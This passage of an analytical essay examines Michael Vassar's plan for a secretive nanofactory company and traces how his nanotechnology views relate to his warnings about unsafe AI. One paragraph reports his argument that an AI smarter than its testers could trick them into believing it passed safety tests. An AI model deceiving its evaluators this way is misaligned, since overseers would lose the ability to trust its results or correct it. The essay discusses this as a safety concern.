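### The effect on jobs

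Vassar estimated that MNT would make 10–20% of US jobs obsolete within a year of its development and 20–40% within two years. He put the figure at 60–80% within a decade, even without AI that has general abilities like those of people. He did not show how he arrived at these numbers.

Vassar expected the early products to nearly eliminate manufacturing and to cut heavily into mining, utilities, construction, transport and warehousing. Those sectors employed about a fifth of American workers in 2006, so the upper estimate for the first year requires nearly all of their jobs to become obsolete within twelve months. The upper estimate for the second year requires an equal number of jobs to become obsolete in the rest of the economy, though Vassar expected little direct effect at first on education, management and food services. The lower estimates are easier to believe, and he added that many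 employers would keep workers for months or years after they stopped needing them.

The estimates are also hard to reconcile with secrecy. A company that spent years selling diamonds and slightly better computers would put few people out of work, so most of the losses would come after it released its main products.

Vassar relied mainly on state unemployment insurance to support the unemployed, and he wanted the company to lobby for longer payments. The company would also supply cheap goods to charities. He thought paying displaced workers directly would make them more resentful. He expected several million people to need further help, which seems low because twenty per cent of American jobs in 2006 was nearly 30 million, and state insurance normally ran out after 26 weeks.

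### Whether the secret would hold

Vassar recognised that secrecy would be of little use if governments were racing to build a nanofactory. He expected conditions more like the early years of the aeroplane, with many small competitors and a general belief that the technology was impossible. In that case, a company could use its nanofactory almost openly and few people would understand what it was doing.

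But the pretended research programme would undermine this, because a company that spent huge sums in public on nanofactories would show everyone that well-funded people took them seriously. The apparent cost might deter a small firm, but it would hardly deter a government that saw the military value CRN described. The atomic bomb is a worrying precedent, since the Soviet Union tested its first one only four years after the United States did, with help from spies inside the American project.

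The deception is also risky, because borrowing money for research that is already finished would ordinarily be fraud, and a government that discovered it would have a good legal reason to take over the company.

A larger problem is that the owners might abuse the technology if the plan succeeded. They would have no outside shareholders, few employees would know enough to recognise misuse, and the public would have a false idea of what the technology could do. Vassar also expected the company to have enough money to buy public opinion and political influence. These measures would make it harder to steal the technology or interfere with the company, but would also remove most of the people who could stop the owners from abusing it. CRN's point about a nation with sole possession applies equally to a company.

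Much of Vassar's essay analyses what a profit-seeking company would have reason to do whether or not it was responsible. But his claim that the dangers would be manageable depends on the company being unusually responsible, which he assumed at the start. A company prepared to mislead its creditors and ignore regulations seems less likely than most to be that responsible.

### Regulation, open designs and inspection

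Freitas, Vassar's NanoShield co-author, took a different approach. In *Molecular Manufacturing*, he argued against banning research, which he said would fail and would mainly hold back the responsible groups who would otherwise develop defences. The second reason also counts against Vassar's plan, because if one company hides the only nanofactory, nobody else can use one to prepare a defence.

Freitas wanted governments to regulate each use of the technology according to its danger, as they do with fireworks and explosives, from highway flares that anyone can buy to nuclear weapons that only a few states may have. He would still ban free-foraging replicators, as he had proposed in 2000, but allow safer ones, such as those that receive their instructions by broadcast from outside or need an ingredient not found in nature. To deal with people who broke the rules, he again relied on monitoring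 and prepared defences. He expected these to work at least as well as existing defences against harmful living replicators, though those do not prevent pandemics.

The futurist Giulio Prisco was more worried about the power of whoever licensed the designs. In *Globalization and Open Source Nano Economy* (2006), he imagined a community that depended on nanofactories for clothes and other basic goods, and a central authority that withdrew the licences to force it to obey. He wanted volunteers to write free designs for such goods, as they write open-source software. Vassar's locators would give a company the power Prisco feared, because it could use them to switch off products by region.

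Prisco also expected teenage hackers to crack any copy protection manufacturers invented, while Vassar trusted his locks. If hackers cracked the lock on a luxury suit, its designer would lose some money, but cracking a nanofactory's locks could let someone build weapons. Free designs would not solve this problem, and they would be useless to a community whose nanofactory was locked against building them. Prisco did not say who should control the machines. His proposal could work alongside Phoenix and Treder's, since their central library could include free designs.

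CRN thought open-source development would produce both new weapons and new defences, and that suppressing it might reduce the defences more than the weapons. Cascio suggested the response to SARS as a precedent, because open access to the virus's genome had helped researchers find a treatment. The comparison is less useful for a weapon that its maker can copy in a day than for a disease that spreads over months, because a defence takes time to build and deploy even after someone has designed it.

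The sociologist James Hughes wanted international agencies with the power to inspect laboratories and enforce the rules, by sanctions or if necessary by force. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) named corporate and military secrecy as a principal obstacle. In 2001 the United States rejected stronger inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, which Hughes attributed partly to concern for the biotechnology industry's trade secrets. A company that followed Vassar's advice would be a target for inspectors under Hughes's system.

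Hughes would have let only vetted engineers see the software that controls nanofactories. He also admitted that inspectors can be deceived, that dangerous nanotechnology research could be done in very small facilities, and that the United Nations had failed to enforce its will even in Darfur. His agencies would probably miss some secret projects, but they would at least give someone outside the company the authority to investigate it, which Vassar's plan does not.

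### Secrecy and a worldwide shield

In his essay, Vassar proposed guarding against deliberate abuse by keeping the technique secret or restricting it to extremely trustworthy parties, but he proposed no defence in case this failed. NanoShield was meant to be such a defence, and a company that kept its lead for a few years could give its builders the head start they need.

The company that controlled the first nanofactory might not want to pay for a shield. Hughes argued that private firms will not pay for defences against a hypothetical catastrophe, because such defences have no market. He pointed to the US government's Project BioShield, which had trouble attracting drug companies even with billions of dollars on offer. The company in Vassar's proposal would be rich enough to pay for a shield out of its profits, but Vassar did not suggest that it should.

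Secrecy would also make a shield harder to design and deploy. Outside researchers could not test sensors against machines they did not know existed. If the company played down what the technology could do, as Vassar advised, governments would have little reason to let defensive machines into their countries. Secrecy also conflicts with NanoShield's apparent call for transparency, and it is hard to see how a worldwide defence could work without telling governments what it was for.

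Governments would also have to trust whoever ran the nanoshield. Bill Joy, the Sun Microsystems co-founder who had called for an end to nanotechnology research, told Freitas in 2000 that a nanoshield looked too "outlandishly dangerous" for anyone to try deploying. Governments would surely be even more suspicious if the offer came from a company that had spent years lying about whether it had a nanofactory.

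The two plans might work in sequence, with the company designing the shield in secret and then revealing enough to negotiate its use. Vassar allowed for a move from secrecy to sharing with partners but did not say when it should happen. With a lead of only a few years, the company would have to begin talking to governments early, while still trying to convince its rivals that a nanofactory was a long way off.

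## How Vassar's concern with nanotechnology relates to his concern with AI

In the last part of *Corporate Cornucopia*, Vassar called uncontrolled AI the "final and most critical danger" of molecular nanotechnology. He considered it worse than theft, war or gray goo. He expected nanofactories to make computers so cheap, and brains so well understood, that it would become easier to build AI than to control it. He thought this would end in human extinction.

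Vassar was already warning people about AI in 2004, two years before he wrote either of his nanotechnology pieces, so his work on nanotechnology probably did not lead to his concern with AI. Nanotechnology seems to have had more effect on his opinion of large institutions.

### The argument from computing power

Vassar thought that someone would need about the same intelligence to build safe AI however much computing power was available, but would need less to build unsafe AI as computing power grew. Cheap computing would therefore increase the number of people who could build a dangerous AI but not a safe one.

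He did not explain in detail why unsafe AI would become easier to build, but he worried that researchers might "evolve" one. A programmer who doesn't understand intelligence well enough to write an efficient program directly could instead generate a huge number of programs, keep those that do best on some test, vary them and repeat, much as natural selection did with animals. This takes far more computing but much less insight, and the programmer may end up with a capable AI without knowing what its goals are. Detailed knowledge of the brain could also make up for a lack of insight, because someone could copy a mechanism without understanding why it works.

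Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, has a half-joking version of the same idea. His "Moore's Law for Mad Science" is that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months (quoted in Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*).

A small drop in the IQ needed to build AI can matter a lot, because there are many more moderately clever people than extremely clever ones. Suppose, for illustration, that building any AI takes an IQ of 145 and building a safe one takes 160. On the usual bell curve, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 43 people can build an AI for every one who can build it safely. After 22 and a half years of Yudkowsky's law, the IQ needed to build any AI falls to 130, and the ratio rises to about 720 to one.

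Bostrom later made a similar argument in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, he thought more hardware would let people build AI with less understanding and more brute force. He also thought it would give small projects a better chance, and he expected them to be less concerned with safety.

*Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) describes another danger of cheap computing. If the software for human-level AI turns out to be very hard to write, a great deal of cheap hardware may be available by the time somebody writes it. The AI could then be copied until AIs outnumbered people. This "computing overhang" would leave even a skilled team little time to correct a mistake.

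### Whether more computing could also help safety

The most doubtful premise is that computing does nothing to make safe AI easier. Researchers can use computers to test an AI in many more situations, study what happens inside it, and have one AI check the work of another. In his talk *Memes and Rational Decisions*, Vassar had already given a reason to distrust testing. An AI more intelligent than its testers could trick them into thinking it had passed, and he considered it irrelevant to test an ethical system on anything less intelligent.

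His second point seems too strong. If a method of controlling AI fails on a weak system, that is a good reason not to trust it on a strong one, but success on a weak system is much less informative. Extra computing is therefore probably better at exposing bad methods than at proving a method safe.

Vassar's conclusion can hold even if computing helps somewhat with building safe AI. If U is the intelligence needed to build any AI and S is the intelligence needed to build a safe one, the gap S − U grows whenever U falls faster than S. Yudkowsky (2006), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, thought the gap would probably grow. He could not see how nanotechnology would make it easier to develop Friendly AI, his term for AI whose goals are reliably good for people. He therefore wanted Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology, and he expected it to help with nanotechnology's dangers.

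Nobody has built a nanofactory, but computing for AI has grown enormously using conventional chips in very large data centres. The argument therefore no longer needs nanotechnology. Its premise that computing can substitute for understanding still holds, since developers now train very capable AI systems without being able to explain fully how they work.

The argument fits lone researchers better than it fits the companies that now lead the field. Training the strongest systems is so expensive that few organisations can do it, however many clever people there are. For now, the judgement of those organisations therefore matters more than the number of people above some threshold of intelligence.

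### Limiting computers and making people more intelligent

Selling only slightly better computers would help Vassar's company hide its nanofactory, and it was also a safety measure. He wanted the computers to be cheap enough to dominate the market and stop other firms from making gradual improvements, but not so cheap that they helped anyone else develop AI or molecular nanotechnology.

It is doubtful that such a gap exists. Suppose the company sells four times as much computing per dollar as anyone else, all its rivals give up, and it then makes no further improvements. If computing per dollar would otherwise have doubled every two years, the world has more computing for the first four years than it would have had, and less only after that. Vassar assumed that the company would be only a few years ahead. If it offered only twice as much computing per dollar, the delay would begin after two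 years, but rivals who expected to catch up that soon would have little reason to close. The company could threaten to cut prices again, though this would reveal how much it was holding back.

A limit on computing per dollar also does little to stop a rich buyer, who can buy more machines. Current proposals try to address this by involving governments. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon, who now leads MIRI, discusses whether chip tracking, inspections, thresholds on AI training and an agreement between the United States and China could provide more time. Such measures would also be hard to enforce, but they could apply to every large buyer.

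Vassar thought the largest risk was that some of the company's thousands of researchers might try to evolve an AI on its advanced computers. He suggested making only low-powered computers, or machines restricted to particular jobs such as simulating molecules, but admitted that this was a stopgap. He also expected molecular nanotechnology to speed up AI development whatever the company did, perhaps mainly because people would have more free time for long personal projects.

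His longer-term remedy was to shift the world's research from making machines more intelligent to making people more intelligent. Anti-ageing medicine might also help, because people who lived longer could spend more time thinking about a problem. He believed that people could eventually develop AI safely and prevent unsafe AI permanently.

More intelligent people would also be better at building unsafe AI. In the earlier example, with requirements of 130 and 160, raising everyone's IQ by 15 points would cut the ratio from about 720 to one to about 120 to one. That helps a lot if the most capable people usually build AI first or can stop the others. But the share of people who could build some kind of AI would rise from about 2% to 16%, which is much worse if one careless person could cause a disaster.

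Vassar's remedies also conflict. He wanted the company to be very careful about who received devices for studying the brain, yet researchers would probably need such devices to make people much more intelligent. The company could keep the work in a few trusted laboratories, but this would slow it down.

Yudkowsky doubted that human enhancement would arrive in time. He thought biological work would be slow, regulators might forbid the experiments, and even a genius needs years to learn a field. He also argued that anyone who understood the brain well enough to upgrade a computer copy of it would probably already know enough to build AI. He did not rule out an easier method of enhancement, but he was unwilling to stop work on Friendly AI to wait for one.

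Holding back computing has a drawback if other dangers are more urgent. *Superintelligence 27* reports Kenzi Amodei's argument that, because we see no alien civilisations, something may usually destroy civilisations before they spread through space. It is probably not AI, because an AI that destroyed its makers and then spread would also be visible. This would be a reason to worry more about dangers that come before AI. The argument is weaker if such an AI would spread at nearly the speed of light, because observers would have almost no time to see it before it reached them.

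### Which concern came first

Vassar knew about nanotechnology before he took up AI risk as a cause. An excerpt from James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, reprinted as Greater Kashmir's *Looking into the Future*, describes him as "toying with the idea" of working on nanotechnology's dangers until 2003. That year he met Yudkowsky, whose work he had read online for years, and learned about the threat from AI, which Barrat calls more imminent and dangerous. Barrat interviewed Vassar but is summarizing here rather than quoting him. His summary is still the most direct account of the change.

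His Lifeboat Foundation profile gives a slightly different account. After discovering nanotechnology at Penn State, he gradually shifted his efforts to "dealing with the possibility of nanotechnology in light of GAI theory", meaning theory about general AI. The profile gives no date for this shift. In both accounts, ideas about AI changed how he thought about nanotechnology. Neither describes nanotechnology leading him to conclude that AI was dangerous.

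*Memes and Rational Decisions* supports this order. Vassar gave the talk to a group of transhumanists in 2004, according to the person who later posted it on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The date fits the talk's mention of a campaign the Singularity Institute launched that year against Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules meant to stop robots from harming people.

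In the talk, Vassar mentioned nanotechnology and self-improving AI together as dangers that most people knew nothing about, but he urgently advised his audience not to build an AI. He thought that even people as able as Nobel laureates in physics were extremely unlikely to succeed, and that if they did, they were almost as unlikely to leave anything of value in this part of the universe. He described one possible outcome as a sphere of tiny smiley faces expanding at the speed of light.

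He supported the first claim by pointing out that AI researchers had not yet matched the behaviour of an insect. AI has since gone far beyond that, so he greatly overestimated the difficulty. His doubts about giving an AI good values have held up better. He argued that philosophers had never agreed on ethics and that a list of rules would be a poor substitute. He asked his audience to imagine having to obey the code of Hammurabi, the ancient Babylonian king, with no other moral impulses. An AI would have much less in common with the people writing its rules than his audience had with Hammurabi, who was human.

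The argument from computing power may also have come from Yudkowsky's circle. Foresight Institute's *Spring 2004 Gathering* (2004), the programme for a meeting of nanotechnology enthusiasts, lists a work group led by Yudkowsky called "Dangers of Supercomputing". Its first example of a danger from sudden jumps in computing was the "brute-forcing" of AI. Freitas and Van Nedervelde were due to take part in other sessions, but the programme does not mention Vassar. Vassar's argument closely resembles Yudkowsky's, but his 2006 essay does not cite Yudkowsky, and the resemblance alone does not prove that he took the argument from him.

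Vassar's Lifeboat profile also lists a work called *Lead Me Not Into Temptation*. The profile mentions summer 2007 and describes his life before he became president of the Singularity Institute, so he probably wrote the piece by early 2009. The title alone doesn't show what he thought about either technology.

His advice about AI changed more than his view of the danger. In 2004 he told people not to build it, and in 2006 he thought it could be built safely but wanted more intelligent people first. According to his Lifeboat profile, he supported the Singularity Institute's plan for Friendly AI but doubted that it was realistic. As the institute's president, he told Barrat that people should try to develop artificial general intelligence, but with much more caution than they would need for Ebola or plutonium. None of these sources explains why he became more willing to see people try.

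He continued to describe the future as a choice between extremes. In the 2004 talk, the extremes were eternal life and global destruction. He had some sympathy for business and political leaders who dismissed both. He criticized his fellow transhumanists instead, saying that most of them understood the technologies but carried on with their intellectual games. Six years later, Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* quoted him as predicting that either robots would kill you and everyone you love or you would live forever.

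He kept this concern after leaving the presidency. In the publisher's praise for Barrat in *Our Final Invention*, Vassar describes the subject as "humanity's most critical challenge". A later interview is titled *Better-Than-Human AI Would Undoubtedly Eradicate Us, with Michael Vassar* (2015), though Big Think's editors may have chosen the title. These remarks are about AI itself, and none presents nanotechnology as the reason for his concern.

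### His distrust of large institutions

Nanotechnology most clearly influenced how Vassar thought progress happens. According to the Lifeboat profile, he began trying to understand society after "the National Nanotechnology Initiative was stolen", and then studied economics and business. The initiative is a US government research programme that began in 2000. Supporters of molecular manufacturing had hoped it would fund their work, and were angry when most of the money went to more conventional chemistry and materials science.

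According to the profile, he concluded from these studies that the world, seen as a single collective intelligence, had been dying since the First World War, and that important progress would have to come from small groups. In 2004 he had already told his audience not to try to persuade large groups with reasoned arguments. He recommended earning money, perhaps as an actuary, and cooperating with the few people who took the problem seriously.

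The same preference appears in his nanotechnology essay, where government research programmes fail and one company with a few trusted partners keeps the world safe. It also suits the Singularity Institute, a small charity whose staff, he told Barrat, were "the opposite of joiners". Yudkowsky's strategy for AI was similar. He thought raising a hundred million dollars was far easier than bringing about global political change, and he concentrated on making sure the first powerful AI was Friendly. Vassar's essay likewise depends on responsible people owning the first nanofactory.

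The evidence for a general decline is weak. Public money went to a different kind of nanotechnology from the one Vassar favoured, but this may only mean that officials doubted molecular manufacturing would work, as many scientists did. No one has built a nanofactory 20 years later, so their choice looks fairly reasonable. Vassar's own essay also credits governments with developing many important technologies during and after the Second World War, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that civilisation had been dying since the First.

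NanoShield does not fit this outlook well, because it would need the cooperation of governments, in which Vassar had little confidence.
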